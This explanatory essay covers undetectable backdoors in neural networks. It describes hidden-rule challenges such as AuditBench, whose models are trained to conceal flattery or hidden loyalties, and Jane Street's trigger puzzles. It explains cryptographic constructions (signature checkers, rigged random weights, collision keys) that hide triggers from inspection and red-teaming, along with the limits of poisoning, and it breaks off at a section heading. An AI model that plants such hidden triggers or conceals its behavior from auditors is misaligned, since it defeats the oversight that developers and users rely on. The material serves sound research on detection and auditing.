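# Undetectable planted behavior in neural networks and the limits of hidden-rule recovery

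## Hidden-rule challenges and what "undetectable" means

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, so the network's owner can have every weight and still not know what the network will do on an input nobody has tried. Researchers have built many methods for discovering such behavior, and a hidden-rule challenge is one way to test which methods work. A planter puts a rule or behavior into a network, and a solver, who may be a person or a program, has to recover it without knowing in advance what it is.

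Researchers can score a detection method on a planted behavior because they know what was planted. If a method reports that an ordinary model secretly favors one country, nobody knows the right answer to check it against. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 known behaviors such as flattery or a hidden political loyalty, and then trained them not to disclose the behavior when asked. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses, which another language model compared with the planted behavior. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue. Most of that gain came from models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it.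 The tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations.

Figures like these can rank tools, but a failed run doesn't show whether the method was weak or the task was impossible for any method. In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street offered the public three large language models with planted triggers. By the firm's count, as relayed in tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, three people found the full trigger and behavior of the first model, and nobody fully identified the other two. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes getting nowhere with prompts and internal activations, then switching on the last day to comparing the first model's weights with those of the public model it was built on. That exposed the trigger, a starting board for the Game of Life (a simple grid simulation) drawn in dots and capital O's. The earlier method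 had therefore been too weak for the first model, but the failures on the other two don't show whether any method could have succeeded.

Cryptographers have proved that, for certain networks, a planter can hide a rule from every efficient inspection. The significance of this result depends on what the solver is trying to recover and on what "undetectable" means.

### Presence, mechanism, trigger

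Take a bank's network that reads a loan application and answers "approve" or "refuse". A planter alters it so that it approves any application with a certain password in the comments field and otherwise behaves as before. A challenge built on this network could set the solver any of three tasks:

- **Presence:** decide whether anyone planted a rule at all.
- **Mechanism:** explain how the network computes the rule, for instance by scrambling the comments field and comparing the result with a stored value.
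- **Trigger:** produce the password.

A solver can succeed at one of these tasks without succeeding at the others. For example, a solver with a copy of the original network can establish that a planted behavior is present just by noticing that the weights differ, and one who guesses the password knows the trigger but not the mechanism.

Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* recounts an earlier puzzle that presented the reverse case, in which the solver knew the full mechanism but not the trigger. The firm published a network with all its weights, and the network output 0 for almost every input. A student named Alex saw at once that every weight was a whole number, so ordinary training had not produced the network. After days of work, he established that it computed MD5, a standard hash function (easy to run forwards and hard to reverse), and compared the 16-byte result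 with a value he could read off a late layer. He still had no input that would produce that value, but he eventually found one by trying pairs of English words.

Trained language models show a similar gap between detecting that something was planted and finding its trigger. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred models with planted triggers and found it easy to tell that something about them was odd. Recovering the trigger was hard, even for a solver who knew what behavior to look for. Two methods that searched for text producing that behavior never recovered the planted trigger, because they found other strings with the same effect. A method that also measured how sharply each token disturbed the relevant weights recovered it 42% of the time. An input that makes a model misbehave may therefore not be the planted trigger, since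 clean models have such inputs too.

### A comparison between two procedures

For years "undetectable" meant, in this field, that the known detectors had failed. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT cryptographer, told Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* that this reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when people built working systems without a theory of why they were secure. He and three co-authors supplied a definition. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, start from an honest training procedure, Train. It receives examples from a data distribution and a number n, the security parameter, which sets the scale of the problem. It returns a classifier h that labels each input +1 or −1. A backdoor is then a pair of algorithms:

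- **Backdoor** receives what Train receives and returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret key, bk.
- **Activate** takes an input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′ such that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

Whoever holds the key can flip the network's decision by changing the input by at most a small amount γ. In the 2022 paper's hypothetical example, a dishonest training company sells this as a "profile-cleaning" service, telling loan applicants which last digits of the requested amount to change.

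The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if no efficient test can distinguish the classifiers that Backdoor returns from those that Train returns. So if Train reliably returns accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too, because otherwise an accuracy check would tell them apart. Triggers must therefore be very rare in the ordinary data.

Undetectability is thus a property of two procedures rather than of any single list of weights. Alex's whole-number network would be distinguishable from the output of any normal Train. If the honest procedure had also produced hand-built circuits, he could have learned nothing from the whole numbers. The dependence on Train also limits which networks the proofs cover. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proof against solvers who see every weight covers networks whose weights come from a known random distribution.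 A pre-trained model has fixed weights, and nobody can write down the distribution they came from, so the detection problem lacks its natural baseline.

### Access, time and advantage

With black-box access, the solver can only submit inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the solver sees the full description of the network, including every weight. In their MIT lecture notes *Backdoors in ML Models*, Choi and Wu (2026) also give the white-box solver the training data. They note that no efficient black-box test can detect the backdoor built from digital signatures, but someone reading the weights could find the part of the network that checks signatures.

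For either kind of access the requirement has the same form. Let A be a detector that outputs 1 when it judges a network planted. Then

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

must hold for every A that runs in polynomial time. The left-hand side is the detector's advantage. It is 0 for a detector that ignores the network and tosses a coin, and 1 for a detector that is always right. Polynomial time means that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. A negligible quantity eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. So 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/n¹⁰ is not. The two notions fit together: given enough fresh networks from the same source, a detector with advantage 1/n¹⁰ could build up near-certainty in polynomial time, and a detector with negligible advantage could not. Both describe growth as n increases, though, and neither gives a number of hours for one particular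 network.

When the condition holds, the two distributions of networks are computationally indistinguishable. A different standard drops the time limit and asks how far the distributions differ at all. The usual measure is total variation distance,

d(ρ₁, ρ₀) = ½ ∫ |ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)| dx,

where ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the two probability densities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap, and it equals the largest advantage that any detector could have, however long it ran. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time are 0.01 apart, so no analysis of a single toss tells them apart with an advantage above 0.01.

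Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound of this kind for a class of deep networks that begin with a fixed random layer. Unlike the key in the loan example, theirs yields pairs of distinct inputs with almost the same output. The statistical distance between clean and backdoored networks shrinks roughly as √(m/n), where n is the number of inputs to the first layer and m the smaller number of outputs. This distance is small for suitable sizes but not negligible, and they show that an efficient test can pick up a faint signal of about that size. Even with unlimited computing time, a solver could barely detect whether a backdoor was planted. Such a solver could find a working key by exhaustive search, so the key is hidden only from solvers with limited time. But finding a key would hardly help to detect planting, because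 clean networks of this design almost always contain such keys too.

### What guessing costs

The simplest reason a search can take too long is that there are too many candidates. Suppose the loan password is a string of random bits and the solver can only guess. A 20-bit password has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possibilities, and at a thousand queries a second the solver can try them all in under eighteen minutes. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities. A 128-bit password has about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Trying them all at a billion guesses a second would take 3.4 × 10²⁹ seconds, or about 10²² years, far longer than the universe's age of roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years.

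Goldwasser and her co-authors build the same arithmetic into a network as a warm-up. They split the input's coordinates into n groups and let the backdoor fire only if, in every group, the parity of the signs matches one bit of a secret string. Any given input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but the planter, who knows the string, can make any input pass by changing at most n coordinates. However, the network contains the string, so a solver with white-box access can find the added checking circuit and learn how to use the backdoor without guessing.

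The number of possible inputs can also overstate a puzzle's difficulty, because a solver who uses every available clue may have far fewer candidates to try than the length of the hash or trigger suggests. The hash in Jane Street's MD5 puzzle was 128 bits long, but its input was two lowercase English words, as hints in the puzzle suggested. A list of 10,000 words gives 10⁸ ordered pairs. Alex's first list was that long and did not contain the answer, but a list ten times longer gives 10¹⁰ pairs, which would take ten seconds to check at a billion per second. In the firm's later contest, the trigger of a smaller warm-up model was the first 15 digits of pi. There are 10¹⁵ strings of 15 digits, but tushard reports the organizers' remark that the model often reacted to any general mention of pi.

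### Proof by reduction

Counting the candidate rules can show only that blind guessing will fail. Calling a task impossible requires ruling out every shortcut, including those nobody has thought of yet. Cryptographers do this by reduction, which means showing that any successful shortcut would also solve another problem that experts believe is hard.

Suppose the hard problem is to tell apart two sources of random numbers, one plain and one subtly rigged, and that Train and Backdoor differ only in which source they use to fill part of a network. Anyone with an efficient detector for the backdoor could then solve the hard problem. They could put a batch of numbers of unknown origin into a network, finish the training honestly, and run the detector on the result. The network would be just what Train produces if the batch was plain, and just what Backdoor produces if it was rigged, so the detector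 would tell the sources apart with the same advantage it has in telling the networks apart. Therefore, if no efficient algorithm can tell the sources apart, no such detector exists.

This argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it covers future interpretability methods as well as today's. Its weak point is the assumption that certain problems are hard to solve. In the 2022 proofs for white-box access, those problems are finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices (regular grids of points) and finding a planted clique (a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph). No one has proved that either problem is hard, but decades of attempts to solve the lattice problem efficiently have failed, and new encryption standards depend on its hardness.

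Reductions can also relate the difficulty of one recovery target to that of another. This matters because a solver in a hidden-rule challenge usually knows already that a rule is there. Suppose Train produces only robust classifiers, whose decisions no small change to an input can flip. Then anyone who could efficiently find triggers could also detect presence, by running the search and checking whether the input it returns flips the decision. White-box undetectability therefore rules out an efficient search for triggers. If Train produces less robust classifiers, the argument fails because the same search might succeed on clean networks too.

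Researchers have drawn different lessons from these results. Goldwasser and her co-authors treat them as a limit on what inspection can detect, so anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives grounds for reading them as a worst case, because it proves that defense is possible when the defender has a particular input to judge, the trigger is random, and the network computes a simple enough kind of function. Bogdanov and colleagues conclude that some natural networks "inherently possess cryptographic properties", in which case parts of a network's behavior may be impossible for any efficient solver to recover, even when nobody has planted anything.

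## Rules that querying cannot reveal

One reason to think hidden-rule recovery has a real limit is that a planter can add a backdoor to any classifier, whatever procedure trained it. Nobody with only black-box access can find this backdoor unless they can also forge digital signatures. A solver who has the weights can learn that the rule exists and how it works, yet still be unable to trigger it.

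### Digital signatures

A digital signature is a string of bits that shows who approved a message. A phone maker, for example, signs each software update, and its phones check the signature before installing the update. The phones can check signatures but can't make them, so taking a phone apart wouldn't help a thief pass off a fake update.

A signature scheme consists of three algorithms:

- **Gen** produces a secret signing key, sk, and a public verification key, vk.
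- **Sign** takes sk and a message m and returns a signature σ.
- **Verify** takes vk, m and σ, and accepts or rejects.

The scheme is secure if no polynomial-time attacker who has only vk can forge a signature with more than negligible probability, even after requesting signatures on many messages of their choice. A forgery is any valid message-signature pair that the attacker did not receive from those requests.

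A program that verifies signatures, unlike one that stores a password, contains only the verification key vk, which is enough to recognize a valid signature but doesn't help anyone make one.

### A checker beside the classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues attach a signature checker to a finished classifier h. They treat each input as three parts: w, which is most of the input; y, a single bit; and σ, the last n bits. The backdoored classifier is

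h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

In an ordinary loan application, the last n bits are data, such as the low-order digits of some amounts. They have a negligible chance of forming a valid signature, so the checker rejects them and the output is h's, as usual. To get a particular application approved, where +1 means "approve", the planter sets y to 0, signs (w, 0) with sk, and writes the signature over the last n bits. The checker accepts the signature, and the output is (−1)⁰ = +1 regardless of what h would have output.

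This changes at most n + 1 bits, so the altered application is within distance √(n + 1) of the original. The signature covers w, so one applicant's signature is useless to another. The planter needs no training data and does no retraining.

### Why finding the backdoor would mean forging a signature

If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), then every training procedure Train has a black-box undetectable backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues call the existence of one-way functions the minimal cryptographic assumption. It is enough to prove the theorem because cryptographers can build a secure signature scheme from any one-way function.

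The proof is a reduction from forgery. Suppose a detector can tell h̃ from h with advantage ε by querying. The two classifiers give the same answer to every input that lacks a valid signature, so the detector learns nothing until it submits an input that has one. It must therefore submit such an input with probability at least ε. A forger can exploit this as follows:

1. Take a verification key vk whose signing key is unknown.
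2. Train a classifier h honestly and attach a checker that uses vk.
3. Run the detector on the result, and test each of its queries with Verify.
4. Output the first query that Verify accepts.

This produces a forged signature with probability at least ε. If the scheme is secure, ε must be negligible.

The same reasoning covers part of what a solver can do with white-box access. Any input on which h̃ and h disagree must contain a valid signature, and having vk doesn't help anyone make one. So even a solver who has every weight can't efficiently find an input where the two classifiers differ, whether they search by trial and error, by following gradients or by any other method.

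Further training is unlikely to remove the backdoor. Gradient descent changes a weight only when a small change to it would affect the model's error on the training examples. Those examples contain no valid signatures, so in most natural versions of the construction the checker's output stays constant and its weights don't change. Goldwasser and her co-authors also prove that a planter can rebuild any network so that gradient descent leaves all of its weights unchanged. The rebuilt network has one extra layer and is larger by a constant factor.

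### Why leaked triggers do not help

A planter who uses a backdoor risks exposing some triggers. The bank might discover that certain applicants cheated and study their files. In the simpler parity backdoor, the parities of the signs in each group of coordinates must match a secret string, so anyone who knew the grouping could recover the string from one such file. With the signature backdoor, the file reveals one signature on one application, and the scheme is designed to be secure even against attackers who have seen many signatures.

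Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability and define it by comparing two solvers. Both receive h̃ and try to find two nearby inputs that get opposite decisions. One can also request triggered versions of any inputs from the planter, but may not submit one of those as its answer. The backdoor is non-replicable if this help makes only a negligible difference to what an efficient solver can achieve.

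The proof shows how the solver without help can imitate the one with help. The unaided solver generates a new pair of keys, replaces the verification key in h̃ with the new one, and can then make triggered inputs for the altered network as freely as the planter could for the original. It then runs the aided solver's method on the altered network. Any new input pair this produces can't depend on a forged signature, so it must exploit some weakness of h itself, and it also works on the original h̃.

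The definition has to be comparative because small changes to an input can make most classifiers err. In their lecture notes, Choi and Wu show that if a classifier errs on even 1% of random d-bit inputs, then almost every input is within roughly √d bit flips of an error. A valid signature can be much shorter than √d bits, so the planter needs far smaller changes. The guarantee becomes absolute only when Train returns perfectly robust classifiers. Every input then has a trigger nearby, and nobody without the key can find one.

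### A working version

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built the signature backdoor for image classifiers. They hid a message and its signature in the least significant bits of an image's pixels, where a viewer can't see the change. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the clean classifier was right 80.11% of the time. The backdoored classifier's accuracy was the same when the signature was in the wrong place, but fell to 1.03% when it was in the right place. A single wrong pixel stopped the backdoor from activating.

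The theory leaves out some practical difficulties of implementation. One of the two signature schemes, designed to withstand quantum computers, produces 2,420-byte signatures, which do not fit into the 32-by-32-pixel images of another standard collection. Decoding these signatures from ImageNet pictures was also slow, taking up to 25.8 times as long as an ordinary prediction. The program tries to decode every image, even those without a signature, so a solver who could time the answers might notice something wrong. The formal definition of black-box access covers only the outputs, but a real challenge may also leak other information, such as timing.

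### What the weights give away

Someone who reads the network's weights can see the checker in the 2022 construction, and Goldwasser and colleagues say they make no effort to hide it. They show that a checker for one family of signatures, based on lattice problems, fits into four layers. They suggest that this checker would look more like part of a trained network, but they don't prove that it would escape notice.

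A solver with the weights can therefore learn both that the rule exists and how it works. That is also enough to disable the rule. Choi and Wu point out that the bank could overwrite the last n bits of every application with random bits before passing it to the network. The solver still can't produce a trigger, so in a challenge that counts only triggers, someone who had explained and disabled the backdoor would score the same as someone who had found nothing.

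The 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) proves that it can when the training procedure ends by obfuscating the network.

### Mechanism without trigger: the MD5 puzzle

Jane Street's MD5 puzzle shows the same gap in a network that people took apart. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026) counts 2,721 layers in the network, and the firm's only advice was to start with the last two. Jane Street later described how Alex, a student, solved the puzzle.

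The last two layers turned out to be an equality test. For each of 16 bytes, the network compares a computed value v with a stored value t by calculating

ReLU(v − t − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − t) + ReLU(v − t + 1),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For whole numbers this equals 1 when v = t and 0 in every other case. The final layer adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the total is positive only if all 16 bytes match. Alex could read the stored bytes directly from the weights. He then had to work out how the rest of the network turned an input into the other 16.

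He first tried to avoid having to understand the network. He rewrote all of it as a set of equations over whole numbers and gave them to a solver, which ran without finishing. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the nodes only passed a value along, so he merged these with their neighbors to make the problem smaller. He also merged nodes with identical inputs. This cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

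Next he worked out the largest value each node could take. Many nodes could only be 0 or 1, so he restated the problem as a SAT problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of logical conditions. A day of computing reduced the problem from 200,000 variables to 20,000, but then progress stopped.

Alex made progress when he asked what someone would build to make a puzzle that search couldn't solve. An irreversible function seemed likely. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, and he learned from ChatGPT that common hash functions have this kind of structure. He fed test strings into the network, computed several standard hashes of the same strings, and found that only MD5 matched.

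He also noticed that the network gave wrong hashes for inputs longer than 32 characters. He spent two days matching its neurons to the variables of the MD5 algorithm and traced the fault to the first seven layers, which stored the input's length incorrectly. When he reported this, he learned that the designer had not intended the bug. He now understood the network in great detail, but he was no closer to finding an input that would trigger it.

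In the end he guessed, and a large enough word list produced "bitter lesson", the title of an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Knowing the mechanism helped because he could test guesses with an ordinary MD5 program instead of the network. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* reports doing the whole job in about 1.2 seconds by reading the stored bytes and trying phrases from Sutton's essay, which is a natural place to look only for someone who already suspects the answer.

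Alex's first word list, which proved too short, gave 10⁸ pairs, about as many possibilities as a 27-bit password. A random 128-bit secret would have had more than 10³⁰ times as many.

If the designer had used a random secret, only the stored bytes in the network would have been different. Alex could have done the same analysis and understood the mechanism equally well, but he would have had no way to solve the puzzle. He could not have determined from the weights whether the secret was random. He inferred that the puzzle must be solvable because someone had published it as a puzzle.

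The puzzle illustrates the 2022 theorem but is not an instance of it. Its difficulty depends on MD5, while the theorem assumes only that some one-way function exists. The rule is also replicable, since anyone who hears the phrase can use it. A person chose the puzzle's secret to be guessable, whereas in a signature scheme Gen picks the key at random, so a solver has no favorite phrases or famous titles to try.

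### Language models

The signature construction concerns classifiers, but a similar result holds for transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoors that a defender can't trigger even with white-box access. These backdoors defeat some kinds of formal verification and automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for inputs that make a model misbehave. A developer testing such a model before release would see only its ordinary behavior.

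"Unelicitable" is a weaker claim than "undetectable". Draguns and colleagues say that their backdoors are not completely undetectable to someone who reads the weights, although they can be harder to detect than some earlier designs. They also report that the backdoors withstood the best available removal methods. A solver might correctly report that one of these models contains something planted without ever seeing what it does.

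### Rules planted by training

In both of these constructions, the planter builds the rule directly into the network. Most planted behavior in language models is instead learned from examples that the planter adds to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this method can't produce the same kind of protection.

Suppose the planter labels a set of inputs according to whether the secret rule applies to them, and the rule enters training only through these labels. If the backdoor works, the trained model responds correctly to inputs outside the set, so training has learned the rule from labeled examples. Anyone else with as many labeled examples could run the same training and learn the rule equally well. A planter therefore cannot install a rule this way if no efficient algorithm can learn it from examples.

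Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, and there were two rules, each with a secret key:

- **Sparse rule:** fire if the number at one secret position is at least 512.
- **Dense rule:** multiply each number by its own secret weight, add up the results, divide by 1,024, and fire if the remainder is at least 512.

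With 10,000 triggered examples, the planter's models followed the sparse rule on 86% to 94% of new inputs, counting triggers and non-triggers equally. A solver who trained on their own labeled examples could predict it 85% to 93% of the time. On the dense rule, both stayed at about 50%, the level of chance. The planter's models had classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorized many of the answers without learning the rule. Both keys were secret, but only the sparse rule was simple enough to install, and that simplicity also let the solver learn it.

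This helps solvers, but less than it may seem to, because the solver in Kaneko's proof already has a supply of triggered examples. In a hidden-rule challenge, finding even one is usually the task. Contestants in Jane Street's later contest with language models started with no triggered examples. According to tushard, about 15 of them found the warm-up trigger, far more than solved any of the three main models.

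Learning a rule, in Kaneko's sense, also means predicting whether it fires on a given input. Someone who holds a network with a signature backdoor can already do that by running the checker, but this doesn't help them find a trigger. Kaneko says explicitly that the results do not cover detecting a backdoor or eliciting a single trigger.

One experiment starts without examples. Kaneko used an existing tool, Piccolo, to search the backdoored model for likely triggers, and then labeled inputs by running the model on them. The rule fired only if an input contained all of k secret strings. When k was 1 or 2, the solver needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For k from 3 to 8, it needed roughly three times as many, and at 10 most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. So for the simpler rules, the solver could start from the weights alone.

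*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes an even simpler case. A small language model answers questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" and normally ignores a wrong suggestion from the user. After training on altered examples, it agrees with the wrong suggestion whenever the prompt begins with a short phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:". Its accuracy on other prompts stays at about 88%. A solver who can only query the model would have to guess the phrase, like a password. The phrase does leave a readable trace in the fine-tuned weights, but a signature checker's weights contain no trigger to read.

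## Rules hidden in a network's random weights

A solver who reads the weights can find a signature backdoor, because its checker is an extra part that an honest network would not contain. Goldwasser and colleagues also designed backdoors that add no extra part. Some training procedures start by filling a layer with random numbers. The planter uses a secret to choose those numbers and follows the rest of the procedure honestly. If no efficient test can tell the chosen numbers from random ones, even a solver with every weight and all the training data can't tell whether anyone planted a rule.

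### A shift that flips every feature

One of these backdoors is for random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007. The method trains a network with one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer has a vector r of random weights, drawn from the normal distribution (the bell curve, also called Gaussian), and a random offset b between 0 and 1. Given an input x, the unit computes a feature

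cos(2π(r·x + b)),

where r·x means multiplying the matching entries of r and x and adding up the results. The output layer gives each feature a weight, adds everything up, and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. Training adjusts only these output weights. The random numbers in the hidden layer never change.

A cosine of this form repeats when the quantity in the inner brackets grows by 1, and changes sign when it grows by ½. Take a unit with r = (0.3, 0.4) and b = 0. For the input x = (1, 1), r·x is 0.7 and the feature is cos(2π × 0.7), or about −0.31. Now shift the input by s:

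- If s = (2, 1), then r·s = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The inner quantity rises from 0.7 to 1.7, and the feature is still −0.31.
- If s = (1, 0.5), then r·s = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The inner quantity rises to 1.2, and the feature becomes +0.31.

The result would be the same for any other x and b, because the effect of the shift depends only on r·s.

A shift that flips one feature is easy to find, but flipping the network's decision this way requires a single short shift s for which r·s is close to a half-integer (such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5) in every unit. Every term of the total then changes sign, so the total does too, whatever output weights training produced. The hidden layer has more units than the input has coordinates, so honestly drawn vectors almost never allow such a shift. The planter therefore chooses s first and draws the vectors to fit it. This s is the key, which the planter adds to an input to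 activate the backdoor.

The flip isn't exact, because each r·s differs slightly from its half-integer. These errors could cancel the flip for an input that the network was almost undecided about, so Goldwasser and her co-authors assume that the total is never extremely close to zero.

### Gaussian pancakes

The rigged vectors are distributed like ordinary normal vectors in almost every direction, but along s they collect in narrow, evenly spaced bands because r·s has to be near a half-integer. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) plots both kinds in two dimensions. The ordinary vectors form a round cloud, and the rigged ones form a similar cloud cut into parallel stripes. In higher dimensions the stripes become thin slabs, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes".

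The solver doesn't know which direction to look in for the bands, which are very close together. For an input with 10,000 coordinates, one version of the construction would use a key of length 20 that changes 100 of them. The bands would then be 1/20, or 0.05, apart, while the vectors have a standard deviation of about 1 in every direction. Along almost any other direction, the bands disappear and the vectors follow a smooth bell curve. Spectral methods, a common way to look for planted structure, search for directions in which data vary unusually much. They fail here because the rigged vectors vary about as much along s as along any other direction.

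The evidence that no cleverer method would succeed comes from a problem called continuous learning with errors, or CLWE, which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021. The solver gets many pairs (y, z), where each y is a normal random vector. In one version of the problem, z is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y. In the other,

z = γ(y·u) + e (mod 1),

where u is a secret direction, γ is a large fixed number, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver has to say which version they were given. The pancakes are what remains of the second version after discarding every y whose z is not close to ½.

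The four authors proved that an efficient method for solving CLWE would also find fairly short vectors in any lattice. By the usual reduction, an efficient detector for the backdoor would provide such a method, so none exists if the lattice problem is hard. This holds no matter how the trainer fits the output weights, even with a method designed to make the classifier robust.

The proof also implies that a client can't rule out the backdoor just by verifying that the trainer ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. The client would also need to control where the random numbers came from.

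Goldwasser and her co-authors note that a moderate number of vectors contains enough information to settle the question. A solver with unlimited time could try every possible s and check whether r·s is near a half-integer for every unit, so the only obstacle is computing time.

### What the key is worth

This backdoor's weakness is that it uses the same trigger for every input. If the bank obtained both the original and altered versions of one loan application, it could subtract one from the other to get s, which would work on every other application. A signature backdoor doesn't have this problem, since each signature is valid for only one input. A hidden-rule challenge would therefore be trivial if the solver had one matched pair, but at least as hard as CLWE if the solver had only the network.

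The key may also be less useful than it seems. Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err) than the key provides. This doesn't contradict the proof, but the keyless attack must work about equally well on clean networks, because otherwise it could be used to detect the planted behavior efficiently.

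The difficulty of a challenge built on such a network therefore depends on what counts as an answer. Changing the network's decision with a small alteration to its input is easy, but finding s, or determining whether there is one, is as hard as before. White-box undetectability doesn't protect the triggers here, because the argument for that protection requires robust classifiers. Goldwasser and her co-authors cited some evidence that random hidden layers make networks more robust, but the keyless attack shows that these networks are not robust enough.

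Collins and colleagues tested whether the construction works in practice. They built it with numpy and scipy, two standard Python libraries for numerical work, without special cryptographic software. The finished network contains no instruction that checks for a trigger. It uses the same formula as a clean network, so a solver has no separate mechanism to point to. The team compared the weights and outputs of planted and clean networks, for keys that changed larger and smaller shares of the input, and found no evidence of a difference.

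That result shows how easily someone could plant the backdoor. It is weaker evidence that a determined solver couldn't find it, because general-purpose statistical tests are not a serious attack on CLWE. The tests also don't show how large a network must be before the best lattice methods fail.

The construction also depends on a hidden layer that training doesn't change. Most modern networks start from random weights too, but training changes all of them. Goldwasser and her co-authors leave open whether a planter could rig the starting weights so that a backdoor survives training.

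### A version with ReLU units

The same paper sketches a second version for hidden units that compute ReLU(r·x). The network averages these values and compares the average with a threshold. In a clean network, the random weight vectors r vary equally in all directions. The planter makes them vary slightly more along one secret direction that involves only a few input coordinates. Detecting this extra variation is a case of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which is hard if planted cliques are hard to find.

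To activate the backdoor, the planter adds a multiple of the secret direction to the input, which spreads out the values of r·x. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a wider spread raises the average. For normally distributed values with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average after ReLU is σ/√(2π). An input of length 1 gives σ = 1 and an average of about 0.40. Suppose the planter has doubled the variance of the weights along the secret direction and adds a shift of length 2 at right angles to the input. The variance of r·x becomes 1 + 4 × 2 = 9, so σ = 3 and the average rises to about 1.20.

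But a shift of the same length in an arbitrary direction would also raise the variance, to 1 + 4 = 5, and the average, to 0.89. With these numbers, knowing the secret direction helps only a little. The backdoor also can't lower the average, only raise it.

Its guarantee is also weaker. A detector's advantage must shrink toward zero as the network grows, but the planted clique conjecture does not imply that it becomes negligible in the cryptographic sense.

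### Colliding inputs

In a July 2026 paper, Bogdanov and colleagues sought a backdoor that would be provably useful to the keyholder and would also be hidden from solvers with unlimited time. Their backdoor produces collisions, pairs of different inputs with almost the same output. They measure its usefulness by its strength, which is the smallest output difference an efficient solver without the key can achieve, divided by the largest difference the keyholder ever gets. A backdoor with strength below 1 is pointless because others can do better without the key.

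A collision is a change to the input that has almost no effect on the output, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, where a small change has a large effect. Someone could use collisions to cause false matches in a system that recognizes things by comparing outputs.

The theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- **A random first layer that compresses the input.** This layer multiplies the n input numbers by a table A of normal random numbers, with m rows and n columns, and returns m numbers, where m is smaller than n. Training never changes A.
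- **Later layers that roughly preserve distances.** Inputs that are close together must stay fairly close, and inputs that are far apart must stay fairly far apart.
- **Whole-number inputs from a limited range**, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The paper argues that each condition is reasonable. Random compression is a standard way to shrink data because it roughly preserves the distances between points. Other researchers already limit how much layers can stretch distances, to make networks more robust. Digital data already consist of whole numbers.

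Still, the second condition excludes many networks. Ordinary ReLU units violate it because they turn every negative number into 0, so the construction uses a "leaky" variant that shrinks negative numbers instead. The condition also prohibits any layer after the first from compressing its input. A typical classifier would usually break this rule because it ends by reducing hundreds of numbers to ten or so scores.

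The key is a list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. For any input x, the planter uses x + z as its partner. Since

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

the two inputs are almost identical after the first layer, and the later layers can't pull them far apart.

For example, suppose the table A has one row, (1.30, 0.81, 0.50), and z is (1, −1, −1). Then Az is 1.30 − 0.81 − 0.50 = −0.01. The input (10, 20, 30) gives 44.20, and its partner (11, 19, 29) gives 44.19. Finding z means splitting the three numbers in the row into two groups with nearly equal sums. This is easy with three numbers, but the number of possible splits doubles with each additional number, and when A has many rows, the same split has to balance every row.

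The second and third conditions make the search hard for everyone else. Suppose a solver finds two inputs with nearly the same output. The later layers roughly preserve distances, so the inputs must already have been close together after the first layer. Their difference is then a list of small whole numbers that A maps almost to zero, and finding such a list is hard if the standard lattice problems are. If fractions were allowed, the solver could use school algebra, because A has more columns than rows and so Az = 0 always has a nonzero solution.

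### Why planting leaves almost no trace

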